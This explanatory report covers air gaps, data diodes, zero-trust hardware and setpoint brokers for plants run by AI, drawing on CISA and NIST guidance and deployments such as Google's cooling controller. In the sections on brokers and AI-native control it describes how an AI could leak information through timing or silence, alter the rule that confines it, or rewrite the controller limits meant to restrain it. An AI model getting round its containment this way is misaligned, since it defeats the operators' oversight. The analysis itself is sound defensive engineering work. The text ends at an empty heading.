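# Air gaps and zero-trust hardware for AI-controlled critical infrastructure

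## What are air gaps, zero trust and autonomous infrastructure?

An air gap is a physical separation between a computer system and all outside networks, with no wired or wireless connection between them. Zero trust is a security approach that checks each request by identity, context and risk, rather than granting access based on network location. Engineers apply both to operational technology (OT), the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to office information technology (IT). Power grids, waterworks, reactors and railways all depend on OT. "Autonomous infrastructure" is a looser term for facilities like these where software, and more recently artificial intelligence (AI), makes decisions that human operators used to make.

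Early operational technology (OT) ran proprietary protocols on specialised hardware, and its designers expected it to work without any outside network. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes how cheap Ethernet, Internet Protocol and wireless equipment has been replacing this technology as companies seek remote access and connections to their corporate networks. Control equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, and sometimes for more than 20, so devices designed for isolation now sit on connected networks. AI is another reason to connect OT. Some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security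 Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies.

### How a plant is controlled

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged local computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and breakers. In a water tower, for example, a sensor measures the level in the tank, and the PLC compares the reading with a setpoint, the target value. If the setpoint is 4.0 metres and the sensor reads 3.8, the PLC speeds up the pump. The pump is the actuator, the part that acts on the physical process. The sensor then measures again and the cycle repeats.

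Many PLCs compute the correction by a rule called proportional-integral-derivative control. With r for the setpoint, y for the measured level and e = r − y for the error, the command to the pump is

u = K₁·e + K₂·∫e dt + K₃·(de/dt),

where engineers tune the three constants to the plant. The terms respond to the present error, to its accumulated past and to its rate of change. The setpoint enters the formula only through e, and yet anyone who can change r can steer the pump without touching a line of the PLC's program.

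A supervisory system oversees many such loops. Engineers call it SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) when the sites are far apart, as along a pipeline, and a distributed control system (DCS) when they share one location, as in a refinery. In one layout that NIST describes, the control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, for example every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends them new setpoints as needed. Operators watch the process on a screen, adjust setpoints there and can take over by hand. Loops can also be nested, so that the measurement in one determines the setpoint of another. Their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

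The PLC holds its own program, so it can keep the tank level near 4 metres when the link to the control centre fails. Losing a link can do more damage in a larger system. NIST describes a scenario in which a break in the microwave link of a power grid's SCADA system takes a large generating unit offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a blackout over a wide area.

Hazardous processes often have an additional layer called a safety instrumented system, which uses separate sensors, logic and actuators to bring the process to a safe state when a dangerous condition arises. Designers used to air-gap this system even from the plant's own control system. Some modern versions exchange data with the control system, which is convenient for operators but removes part of that separation.

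The Purdue model, the usual map of this equipment, sorts it into levels by distance from the physical process. The uses of AI in the table follow CISA.

| Level | What sits there | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models, e.g. to spot anomalies |
| 2 | Supervision of a single process; operator screens | Early signs of equipment faults |
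| 3 | Supervision of the whole site; stored plant data | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Language models and AI agents, often on exported data |

Predictive models thus tend to work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are the most general AI systems and tend to work at levels 4 and 5, furthest from the pumps.

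### What people call an air gap

In the strict sense, an air gap means that no cable, modem or radio connects the plant to any outside network. A computer with a working wireless card violates this definition even if nobody uses the card, so someone has to remove it or permanently disable it. In practice, people use the term for four arrangements that vary widely in strength, and the clearest way to rank them is by whom the plant's owner has to trust.

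If a system has no outside connection, an attacker must get a person or an object into the site to reach it. The owner still trusts the technician who brings in updates on a memory stick, the contractor with a laptop and the supplier who loaded the software before delivery. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) classes removable media as a significant route of attack because many control systems are isolated and staff must carry data in and out by hand.

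One-way hardware ranks next. A data diode lets data travel in only one direction, normally outward, so an office can see the level in a tank but cannot send anything back. A cable still joins the two networks, so the plant is not strictly air-gapped. The owner has to trust the maker of the device, the installer who pointed it the right way, and whoever guarantees that no second cable runs around it. People still carry updates in by hand, so the owner also has to trust technicians and suppliers. But no remote administrator can undo the separation by changing a setting. NIST suggests that a one-way gateway between levels 2 and 3 may protect everything below it from an intrusion higher up.

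The protection of a firewalled segment depends on its settings. Segmentation means dividing a network into zones with controlled connections between them, and a firewall is a device that passes or blocks traffic between zones according to rules. NIST recommends rules that permit connections only between adjacent levels, so that a machine at level 4 cannot connect directly to one at level 2, 1 or 0. It also suggests making the rules for outbound traffic as strict as those for inbound. The owner trusts the people who write the rules, everyone with the administrator's password, the firewall's own software and every outside system that the rules admit. If an intruder takes over one of those systems, the firewall may well pass the intruder's traffic as legitimate.

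The weakest form of isolation is a software rule that blocks internet access on a machine with a live network connection. Like a firewall, it is a form of software isolation, which means separation by configuration or code on equipment that remains physically connected. But a firewall is a separate device, while here the machine enforces the rule on itself. The owner has to trust the machine's operating system, every program with permission to change the rule, and everyone who can log in. If the rule is meant to confine an AI system, the owner also has to be sure that the AI cannot change it.

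This order measures how hard it is to reach the plant over a network, but it is a poor guide to how well the plant is run. A strict air gap may be worse than a well-maintained network segment if staff handle memory sticks carelessly. CISA points out that people can bridge air gaps, misconfigure virtual networks and write overly permissive rules, and it tells buyers to avoid components whose security depends on isolation alone.

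### Zero trust, and the hardware version of it

Perimeter security puts a strong border around a trusted interior. Forrester, a research company, quoted a well-known caricature of it in a submission to NIST, which likens the network to a sweet with "a hard crunchy outside and a soft chewy center". An intruder who gets past the border meets little resistance inside. Kindervag (2010) proposed the "Zero Trust Model" as the alternative in *No More Chewy Centers*, a report for Forrester. He wanted to stop distinguishing between a trusted internal network and an untrusted external one and to treat all traffic as untrusted, as he explained that week in Dark Reading's *Forrester Pushes 'Zero Trust' Model For Security* (2010). ISC2's *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025) reports general agreement that he coined the term.

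The idea of zero trust predates the name. In *Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST Special Publication 800-207), Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) trace it to a US defence strategy called "black core", which moved protection from the perimeter to the individual transaction, and to the Jericho Forum, a group that in 2004 publicised the case against relying on a single static defence around a large network. Under their definition, which later guidance builds on, no device or account gets implicit trust because of its location or ownership, and the system authenticates and authorises both the subject and its device before a session begins. Subjects include applications and other non-human entities, so the system must check an AI that requests a setpoint change like any other subject, even if the AI runs on site and belongs to the company. Rose and colleagues stress that zero trust is a set of guiding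 principles, so nobody can buy it as a finished product.

"Zero-trust hardware" applies these principles to physical devices. It is best understood as devices that must prove their identity and their software before other devices act on their commands. In the water tower, the PLC (or a gateway in front of it) would reject a new setpoint until the sending computer had shown that it was the expected machine running the expected program. The computer would show this through attestation, a signed statement of which hardware and software it is running. The signature is only as trustworthy as the component that anchors it, called the hardware root of trust, which is often a dedicated security chip.

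Zero trust does not eliminate trust entirely, despite its name. A root of trust is by definition a component that others trust without further proof, and relying on it means relying on its manufacturer. Some component must also decide which requests to allow, and Rose and colleagues list subversion of that decision process among the threats to a zero-trust system. The approach is still useful because it can reduce the number of things an owner takes on faith and make them explicit.

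Old equipment also limits where zero trust can be used. NIST notes that some PLCs and operator screens cannot support the necessary technology, and it advises owners to apply zero trust mainly at level 3 and above. Many sensors and actuators at level 0 cannot authenticate themselves, so even an authenticated PLC will overfill the tank if someone feeds it a forged reading of 3.8 metres when the water stands at 4.5. CISA says that applying office-style zero trust wholesale to OT is "neither reasonable nor feasible". It also doesn't regard zero trust as a replacement for isolation, and considers the air gaps and segments that older plants already have a useful baseline for it.

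### Safety and security

Safety and security overlap in ordinary speech but must be distinguished in a control room. Safety means that the plant does no physical harm to people, property or the environment. Security means that nobody gains unauthorised control of its systems or data; CISA's formal definition covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. According to NIST, office security programmes usually put confidentiality first, while an operational technology (OT) programme puts safety first, followed by availability, integrity and confidentiality.

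Safety and security can conflict when an operator needs emergency access. Suppose the tower's pump sticks at full speed and the operator must close a valve at once. A strict access system requires a new login, which an identity server on another network must check. If that server is down, the operator can't log in and the tank overflows, even though the system has kept unauthorised people out, as it was designed to. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and recommends procedures written in advance and, where needed, "break-glass" accounts, which are short-lived emergency logins with a strict audit trail. These accounts bypass the normal checks, so an intruder could exploit them too. NIST says safety must take priority: "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

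Cutting a connection during an attack can raise the same problem, because losing communication can itself trigger a fail-safe shutdown. NIST therefore advises owners to work out in advance how well each component can operate with reduced or disrupted links.

Security does not guarantee safety either. A controller whose identity and software pass every check can still send a setpoint of 6 metres to a tank that holds 5. This may be the more important half of the distinction between safety and security for a plant under AI control, because zero trust can establish which system sent a command but not whether the command was wise.

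### How much the AI does

The role of AI in a plant can vary widely, and the most limited role is giving advice. For example, a model predicts that demand will rise at six in the morning and recommends filling the tank early, and the operator decides whether to change the setpoint. Much of what CISA lists for levels 2 and 3 is of this kind. Advice still carries risk, because a model can generate plausible but false information, and operators who rely on it may miss problems the model fails to detect and slowly lose the skill of running the plant by hand.

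A larger step is to let the AI choose setpoints within limits. The model itself sends 4.3 metres, and the PLC accepts any value between, say, 3.0 and 4.5 and rejects the rest. The PLC still runs the pump from second to second, so if the AI stops sending setpoints, the PLC can hold the tank at the last accepted level or return it to a default. No person approves each change any more, so "autonomous" starts to be a fair description, and much of the responsibility passes to the engineers who set the limits.

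Under direct control, the AI itself commands the pumps, valves and breakers. Some control loops repeat within milliseconds, and CISA cautions that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of operational technology (OT). The agency recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. It also wants every AI-enabled process to have, in effect, a local fallback, either conventional automation or manual operation, that takes over when the AI or its link fails. It says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

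All three degrees are possible with a model that runs inside the plant. But a remote AI controller, an AI system outside the plant's control network whose outputs change what the plant does, needs one path to receive readings and another to send commands to a PLC. CISA encourages designs that push data out of the OT network so that an AI can use it without persistent access to the inside. These designs deliver the readings but provide no path for commands. An air gap closes both paths, so under the strict definition, a plant cannot have an air gap and also take its setpoints over a network from a remote AI.

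## Can a remote AI run a plant that is air-gapped?

A remote AI cannot run an air-gapped plant over a network, because the gap blocks both the readings going out and the commands coming in. The AI would need both to correct its own errors, since it has to check the effect of each command before choosing the next.

A hypothetical water tank shows what happens when only one of these paths exists. The tank can hold 1,000 m³, currently contains 600 m³ and supplies a town with 100 m³ an hour. Its engineers consider any volume between 200 and 900 m³ safe. A remote AI sets the speed of the pumps, which can add up to 250 m³ an hour.

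Suppose commands can enter but readings cannot leave. The AI forecasts that the town will use 100 m³ an hour and sets the pumps to match. If the town actually uses 110, the tank loses 10 m³ every hour and reaches its low limit after 40 hours, while the AI keeps sending the same command. A better forecast only delays the problem, because the volume at time t is

V(t) = V₀ + ∫(inflow − outflow) dt,

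and a constant error in the forecast keeps adding up until someone measures the tank. If instead readings can leave but commands cannot enter, the AI can predict to the minute when the tank will run low and can do nothing about it.

A technician could close the control loop without a network by copying the readings onto a memory stick, taking them to the AI and returning with a pump schedule. This brings back the risks of removable media, and it works only for slow processes. As long as demand stays at 100 m³ an hour, the volume cannot rise by more than 150 m³ or fall by more than 100 m³ in an hour, so a decision every hour would keep this tank safe. The method is too slow for a circuit breaker that has to open within a fraction of a second.

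### Four ways to connect a plant and an AI

Owners who want an AI to help run a plant have four broad options, but the plant is air-gapped in the strict sense only if the AI is inside the gap. One of the other options uses a broker at the plant's border. The broker checks each request from the AI against a short list of permitted values and writes a new message to the PLC, so only permitted values from the original request get through.

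| Arrangement | Who can send what inward | Delay | What still works when the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI runs inside the gap | Staff carry in updates and new models | Milliseconds to minutes, depending on the local computer | Everything, since there is no outside link |
| Data flows out one way and a person enters the AI's advice | An operator types in setpoints | Minutes to hours | The whole plant; operators lose only the advice |
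| A broker admits only bounded setpoints | The AI, or anyone who takes it over, sends one permitted value at a time | One time slot, e.g. 5 minutes | The PLC, which holds the last value or returns to a default |
| The link is fully two-way | The AI, its supplier and any intruder on the link can send commands, files or programs | Under a second to minutes | Only the automation that the owner has kept on site |

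The one-way arrangement looks the safest of the three that involve a remote AI, because messages can enter the plant only through a person. But an operator who types in every recommendation without thinking gives the AI almost as much influence as a direct link would, though more slowly.

### When the link fails

If the link to the hypothetical tank fails while the pumps are off, the volume falls by 100 m³ an hour and reaches the low limit of 200 m³ in 4 hours. If the link fails while the pumps are adding 250 m³ an hour, the volume rises by 150 m³ an hour and reaches the high limit of 900 m³ in 2 hours. The tank overflows 40 minutes after that.

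"Hold the last command" is therefore a poor default at either extreme. A safer default is a speed that matches normal demand. Suppose the pumps have 16 evenly spaced speeds, numbered 0 to 15. Speed 6 then adds exactly 100 m³ an hour and keeps the volume steady until demand changes. A better option still is to give the PLC its own level sensor and a simple rule, such as starting the pumps at 400 m³ and stopping them at 700. This rule may waste electricity, but it can run the tank for as long as the equipment lasts.

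Manual operation is the other fallback, but staff may not be able to keep it up for long. A 2026 post on the blog The IT Nerd, *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents thought their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. This figure is only a rough guide, because the blog took it from an industry coalition's report and the respondents were judging their own readiness. Even so, an owner who counts on staff to replace a failed AI should probably test how long they can do it.

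### How much a broker lets through

The broker's main advantage is that engineers can calculate an upper limit on what enters. If it accepts one of N values every T seconds, the most information that it can admit in a day is

(86,400 / T) × log₂ N bits.

For the tank, N is 16 and T is 300 seconds. Each choice among 16 speeds carries 4 bits, and a day has 288 five-minute slots, so the daily total is 1,152 bits, or 144 bytes, roughly the capacity of a single text message.

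The limit holds only if the time slots are fixed. If the AI could choose when to send a value, the timing would carry information too. The broker also has to fill an empty slot with a default speed, or else the AI could use silence as a seventeenth value.

At 144 bytes a day, a 100-kilobyte malicious program would take almost two years to enter the plant, and something inside would already have to be collecting the pump speeds and assembling them into a program. The channel is too slow to deliver most malicious software, but it can easily carry the commands needed to overflow the tank. Running the pumps at full speed from 600 m³ until the water spills takes 32 commands in a row, or 16 bytes. If the PLC holds the last speed it received, a single 4-bit command is enough.

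A narrow channel therefore protects the plant's computers much better than it protects the water. Every command that leads to the overflow is on the permitted list, so only a local check of the tank's level could detect the danger.

### Google's cooling controller and its successors

Google's data centres are the best-known case of an AI controlling industrial equipment from a distance. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that only gave advice on cooling, and managers decided whether to follow it. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported savings of around 40% in the cooling systems. Lazic and colleagues criticised that figure in 2018 for its lack of peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

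The operators' more practical complaint was that carrying out the advice took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes Google's response. Every five minutes, an AI in the cloud took a snapshot of readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The AI discarded any actions in which it had low confidence, then chose those that would use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. It sent its choices back to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own constraints before carrying them out. Operators could leave AI mode at any time, and the on-site rules would then take over.

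By Google's own figures, savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months, measured against performance before AI control. Gasparik and colleagues also say that Google kept the AI within a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings as a result. The 30% and the earlier 40% come from different systems under different limits, so comparing them doesn't show whether removing the person from the control loop made the cooling more or less efficient. The design does show that a plant can have a two-way link to a remote AI without depending on it.

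Google and DeepMind then tried a similar method in ordinary buildings with Trane, a supplier of building-management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live tests at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and Trane's conventional controller ran on alternate days for three months. The researchers left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. This is stronger evidence than Google's before-and-after comparison. The gain over an average building may be larger, because engineers had tuned the conventional controller beforehand. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly treats the tests as two field experiments rather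 than a broad, lasting rollout.

The Trane tests also showed that it is hard to write the list of what a broker should permit. The AI had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. Building managers could easily recognise a violation, but they struggled to state every limit in advance, and some combinations of limits left the AI with no permitted action.

The other difficulty is the amount of data a broker would have to let in. The AI controlled 12 settings and on/off switches every five minutes. If the broker passed each as an ordinary 32-bit number, it would let in about 13.8 kilobytes a day, 96 times as much as the broker at the tank. Rounding each to one of 16 steps would reduce this to 1.7 kilobytes, with some loss of precision.

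More recent deployments have moved beyond buildings. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced that several AI agents now directly control the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator and then integrated them with the plant's control system to use its existing safety functions, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) gives company figures showing that the plant has since used 10–15% less steam and amine, the solvent that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less power.

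Data centres are moving towards faster control. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites energy savings of 14–21% that Zhan and colleagues achieved in a production data centre in 2025. Jim Gao, who helped write Google's 2018 account, now heads Phaidra, which sells AI cooling control. Phaidra's *Breakthrough AI driven liquid cooling management* describes his earlier work at DeepMind. In *Liquid Cooling Agent*, Phaidra claims to have cut control delays from minutes to seconds and temperature spikes from 5–6 °C to about 1 °C when the computing load jumps. It says it tested the product in production with NVIDIA, CoreWeave and Applied Digital. If the cooling has to respond within seconds, local automation has far less time to take over when the link fails than it would at a water tank.

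These deployments are still exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) reviewed 28 studies of AI control, of which 18 used only simulation and 5 ran on physical hardware or in a working facility. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the counts are approximate.

### Moving the AI inside the gap

An owner who insists on a strict air gap can still use AI by running it on site. Some suppliers are preparing for this. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Roy Kok of Mitsubishi Electric Iconics Digital Solutions says the company's automation systems are "largely disconnected from the internet" for security reasons. He expects on-site AI to include both self-contained language models and smaller machine-learning tools for specific jobs such as detecting faults.

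The plant then has to supply the computing power itself instead of relying on a cloud. This seems manageable for a controller like the one in the Trane tests. It learned from about 10,000 examples a month and had a minute to make each decision, although it used that minute to compare a very large number of possible actions. A large language model needs much more powerful hardware. CISA warns that many plants rely on older equipment without the computing capacity or standard data formats that AI needs.

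Models also become less accurate as the plant changes and no longer resembles the data they were trained on, a problem called model drift. Luo and colleagues describe two causes. Scale, dirt and corrosion make a chiller less efficient over months or years, and then a cleaning restores its efficiency at once. Temperature sensors slowly lose their calibration, and their readings jump when someone recalibrates them. Luo's team retrained the model every day on all the data collected so far to address this drift.

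An air-gapped plant can retrain its model daily on site if it has staff who can tell whether the new model is better than the old one. Otherwise, someone has to carry data out and a new model in. Daily updates would mean 365 deliveries a year, each of which could bring in something besides the model. Less frequent updates reduce that risk but leave the plant with an older model.

Isolation also makes it harder for outsiders to notice problems. A supplier with a live connection can watch how its model behaves at many plants and may spot a fault at one before it appears at the rest. If a plant is air-gapped, the supplier sees nothing from it until someone carries the logs out. CISA wants suppliers to tell customers if they find signs that an AI could give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and it wants operators to control when AI features are on. At an isolated plant, such a warning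 has to reach a person who knows how to switch the feature off. The owner could send logs out through a data diode, but the plant would then no longer be strictly air-gapped.

An air gap's most serious limitation is that it doesn't protect the plant from the AI itself. It keeps outsiders away from the controls, but an AI inside the gap already has access to them. If a faulty sensor, poor training or a corrupted update leads the AI to run the tank's pumps at full speed, the water still reaches the high limit in two hours, and nobody outside can send a command to stop it. The plant needs local limits and an off switch as much as it would with a remote AI.

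### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most authoritative advice on these choices is the joint guidance on AI in operational technology that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025. The guidance is voluntary. In October 2026, ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* still cited it alongside newer American advice on zero trust.

The guidance places language models mostly in the business networks, at levels 4 and 5 of the Purdue model, so a language model that changed setpoints from there would be a remote AI controller. The agencies accept designs that push data out and "brokered" designs, in which a broker passes selected data or summaries outward. A broker that let setpoints in would go beyond both designs.

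The agencies' advice on human involvement depends on how active the AI is. If it only makes recommendations, operators can review them through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. If it directly influences control, the agencies urge caution, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also recommend setting thresholds in advance at which the plant returns to conventional automation, and logging the AI's actions under its own identity so investigators can tell them apart from those of people and other machines. Mike Carr of Xona Systems, a security company, similarly recommends in Food Engineering that plants isolate AI tools from direct access to production equipment and have a person approve any change the tools recommend to critical infrastructure.

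The judgement that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions still allows them to draft a maintenance plan or explain an alarm. However, whether a choice is a safety decision can depend on the state of the plant. Choosing a pump speed is mostly a question of cost at 600 m³, but it is a safety decision at 880 m³.

The one-way arrangement with a human operator fits this advice best. An AI inside the gap also fits if it has a fallback and a person supervises it. Google's 2018 controller would fit only partly. It had local checks and a conventional fallback, but it had a standing path into the control system and acted without approval for each change.

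### AI-native control

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control*. They propose rebuilding control systems around AI agents because they consider adding AI to conventional controllers too limiting. In their design, an agent reads a description of the task, writes the control program, installs it, monitors it and rewrites it when the task changes. Liu and colleagues call direct real-time control by AI "fraught with risk", so they leave the actuators to the fixed, predictable program that the agent has written.

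The test used a simulated sorting line, with three coloured lights standing in for the conveyor motor, a sensor and a robot arm. A Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, ran the programs. The agent completed one version of the task with identical products and another in which a camera and a vision model had to tell different products apart. Neither version required human intervention after the initial instructions. But a light can't jam, overheat or injure anyone, so the test is very weak evidence that the method would be safe in a real plant.

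The agent used DeepSeek V4, a large language model. The smaller vision model ran locally on a mini PC with 8 gigabytes of memory. That is far too little for V4, which presumably ran elsewhere. If so, even this small demonstration depended on an outside connection that could deliver whole programs to the controller.

Leaving the actuators to a fixed program makes each action more predictable, but it gives the AI more power over the plant as a whole. An AI that only sends setpoints has to work within the limits in the PLC's program, while an agent that can replace the program can also replace those limits, unless they sit in separate equipment that it cannot change, such as a safety instrumented system. When an AI updates control logic, CISA recommends adding points where a person can intervene, but the demonstration had none after the agent received its instructions.

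Liu and colleagues acknowledge that language models can hallucinate, that an error in a generated program could cause a physical accident, and that the program must always finish on time, whatever hardware it runs on. They suggest translating generated programs into formal models so that engineers can verify their timing and which states they can reach, but their demonstration did not test this. Their design also would not work through a narrow broker. The broker at the tank, which admits 144 bytes a day, would take 139 days to admit a 20-kilobyte control program, so an owner who wanted such an agent would have to open a much wider path into the plant or run the agent on site.

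## How does one-way hardware work?

A data diode makes data flow one way by leaving out part of an ordinary network link. Two computers that communicate over optical fibre normally use two strands, one for each direction, with a light source at the sending end of each strand and a light sensor at the receiving end. An optical data diode keeps only one strand. The light source converts electrical pulses from the sending computer into flashes, and the sensor at the far end converts them back into pulses for the receiving computer. The sender has no sensor on the link and the receiver has no light source, so software on either computer cannot reverse the flow. Stevens (1999), in *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode*, a report for Australia's defence research organisation, calls the lack of a return fibre the essential feature of the device.

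Off-the-shelf equipment needs a workaround to send data only one way, because a standard fibre transceiver shuts down if it detects no incoming light. Stevens added a third transceiver just to shine a steady signal at the sender. In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) used a splitter that feeds some of the sender's own light back to it. Their parts cost about $70, while some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000.

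The cheap version of a one-way link still has a working light source at the receiving end, covered with electrical tape, so its security depends on the cabinet lock. Stevens says an inspector must confirm that no return fibre exists and that nobody has replaced the receiver's sensor with a part that can also emit light. If both conditions hold, the link would still run one way even if every program on both computers were malicious.

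### Replacing the missing replies

Most network traffic depends on replies. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries most file transfers, begins with a handshake in which one computer sends a request to open a connection and waits for the other to reply. A diode lets the request through but blocks the reply, so the sender times out before sending any data. TCP also uses acknowledgements to determine what to resend and how fast to send. Even looking up the receiver's hardware address requires a reply, and Story and den Besten had to enter that address by hand for some programs.

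The usual remedy is to put a proxy computer on each side, so that each network has an ordinary two-way exchange with its own proxy. NIST defines a unidirectional gateway as hardware that cannot send anything back, combined with software that replicates databases and imitates servers and devices. At the water tower, the inside proxy would connect to the database of tank readings like any other client, complete the handshake and acknowledge what it receives. It would then send the readings across the diode by the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which transmits packets without waiting for an answer. The outside proxy would write the readings into a copy of the database and use that copy to answer queries from the office or a remote AI, so no query would cross the diode.

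Stevens's prototype needs little software to transfer data one way. The sending computer transmits a small packet giving the type, length, destination and serial number of the data, then the data, then another small packet marking the end. The receiving computer logs the serial numbers and lists any that are missing. A person takes the list to the sending side, which has kept the details it needs to resend. Stevens rules out sending the list electronically because that would create a return channel. The US Naval Research Laboratory's "data pump" does include a narrow return path for acknowledgements. These make delivery more reliable, but their timing could carry hidden information, and Stevens expected a pump to be much harder to evaluate than a diode.

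Proxies can also make a link seem more reliable than it is. When the inside proxy acknowledges a reading, it confirms only that the reading reached the near side of the diode. Dillon (2026) points out in *Data Diodes and Store-and-Forward*, a blog post for a software vendor, that a correct current value does not prove that every earlier update arrived. The outside copy might show the tank at 4.0 metres and have no record of the minute it spent at 4.9. According to the documentation for Cogent DataHub, a program for such links, if the receiver fails, all data can be lost until the sender next refreshes the connection. A regular, numbered "still running" message at least lets the outside proxy distinguish a failed link from a plant with no new readings to send. Without one, a remote AI could keep calculating from an old reading.

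### How often a file arrives intact

If the link loses each packet with probability p, independently of the others, a file of n packets arrives intact with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a file is sent as n = 1,000 packets and each is lost with probability p = 1 in 10,000, the file arrives intact with probability (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. If the sender transmits every packet twice, a packet is missing only when both copies are lost, which has probability p², or 1 in 100 million. The file then arrives intact with probability (1 − p²)ⁿ, or about 99.999%.

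The second result depends on packets being lost independently, but real losses tend to come in bursts. Suppose the average loss rate stays at 1 in 10,000 but packets disappear in runs of 10. A run then begins about once in 100,000 packets, so a file sent once arrives intact about 99% of the time, because the losses fall on fewer files. Sending each packet twice in a row now lowers the success rate to about 98%. The transmission is twice as long, so a run is twice as likely to hit it, and a run of 10 destroys both copies of at least four packets unless it falls at the very start or end of the file. If the sender instead transmits the whole file and then repeats it, one run cannot destroy both copies of a packet, and the success rate rises above 99.999%.

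In Story and den Besten's Linux tests, 99.99% of lost packets reached the receiving computer, but its program did not read them quickly enough. The losses came in bursts because the memory that holds waiting packets filled up, and the computer discarded new arrivals until the program caught up. Other losses affected about 1 packet in 50 million and were also clustered. Their program, pydiode, therefore sends a group of 100 packets and then repeats the whole group, which protects against a run of up to 100 lost packets.

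Slowing the sender down can make transfers fail more often, although Stevens had advised it for cases where the receiver could not keep up. With one simple receiving program, 99.6% of transfers succeeded at full speed, but only 33% did at a limit of 500 megabits a second.

Error-correcting codes can repair losses with less extra data than a full second copy. In the simplest kind, the sender computes one additional packet from every ten, recording for each bit position whether the number of ones is odd or even. If any one of the eleven packets goes missing, the receiver can reconstruct it from the other ten. This adds 10% to the traffic instead of 100%, but it fails if two packets from the same group are lost. Stronger codes add more repair packets to each group and can survive longer bursts of loss. The table gives some of Story and den Besten's results on Linux, each from 10,000 transfers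 of a billion bits.

| Program | Extra data | Transfers intact | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat, a basic network tool | None | 93.89% | 2.07 s, including a 1 s wait at the end |
| lidi, from France's cybersecurity agency, default setting | 2% repair data | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi, stronger setting | 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 s |
| UDPcast, at 750 megabits a second | 32 repair packets for every 128 | 100% | 3.98 s |
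| pydiode, at full speed | A second copy of everything | 100% | 2.35 s |

After ten thousand successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a plant that sent one such file every minute might lose one every two or three days, so it would still need serial numbers and a way to resend files. The tests covered only two models of computer, and the researchers wrote one of the competing programs. Vendors do not publish comparable figures for commercial diodes.

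Better error correction can also require more code. Pydiode has 1,887 lines and needs only Python's standard library. Lidi has 3,592 lines of its own, but the outside components it uses contain another 887,355. The extra code matters most when the diode carries data into the plant, because the receiving program is then the first thing an attacker's data reaches.

### What the hardware guarantees

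An outward diode, with the plant as the sender, guarantees that no network data enters the plant over that link, but the guarantee doesn't cover other routes into the plant. According to Stevens, even an administrator of the receiving network could not break in through the diode.

A diode enforces one-way traffic only on the link where it is installed. In Story and den Besten's test bench, an ordinary network cable also joined the computers on either side of the diode, so that the sender could control the receiver during the experiments. The diode worked, but the computers still exchanged data in both directions over the other cable. A forgotten modem or a memory stick bypasses a plant's diode in the same way.

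The hardware also does not check whether the outgoing data are true, so the proxies would pass a false tank reading on to a remote AI. An outward diode does not keep the plant's data secret, since malicious software inside the plant could use it to send data out.

An inward diode lets information into a network but not back out over that link, even if malicious software is running on both sides. This suits a military network that needs outside data but must not leak secrets. Harmful files can still enter, though, and Stevens warns that they could corrupt data or overload the system. An inward diode alone is a poor fit for a waterworks because it prevents leaks but doesn't block bad commands, which do more harm there than a leaked reading.

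The two directions correspond to two classic security models that Story and den Besten cite. Under the Bell–LaPadula model, which concerns confidentiality, a system cannot leak data if nothing can leave it. Under the Biba model, which concerns integrity, less trusted systems cannot corrupt a more trusted one that receives nothing from them.

A security certificate for one-way hardware may cover only part of the product. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, a "security target" sets out what the evaluators examined. In one such document on sec-certs, a site that collects them, the evaluation covers a one-way gateway's sending and receiving modules but excludes the connector, the configuration database, the web interface and the system log. The security target for a diode from ST Engineering, a Singaporean manufacturer, lists a single threat, data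 leaking back from the receiving side, and includes assumptions about physical protection, users and the network. Such a certificate supports the claim that the flow is one-way, but it provides little evidence that the surrounding software is safe or that the owner has met the assumptions.

### Letting something in

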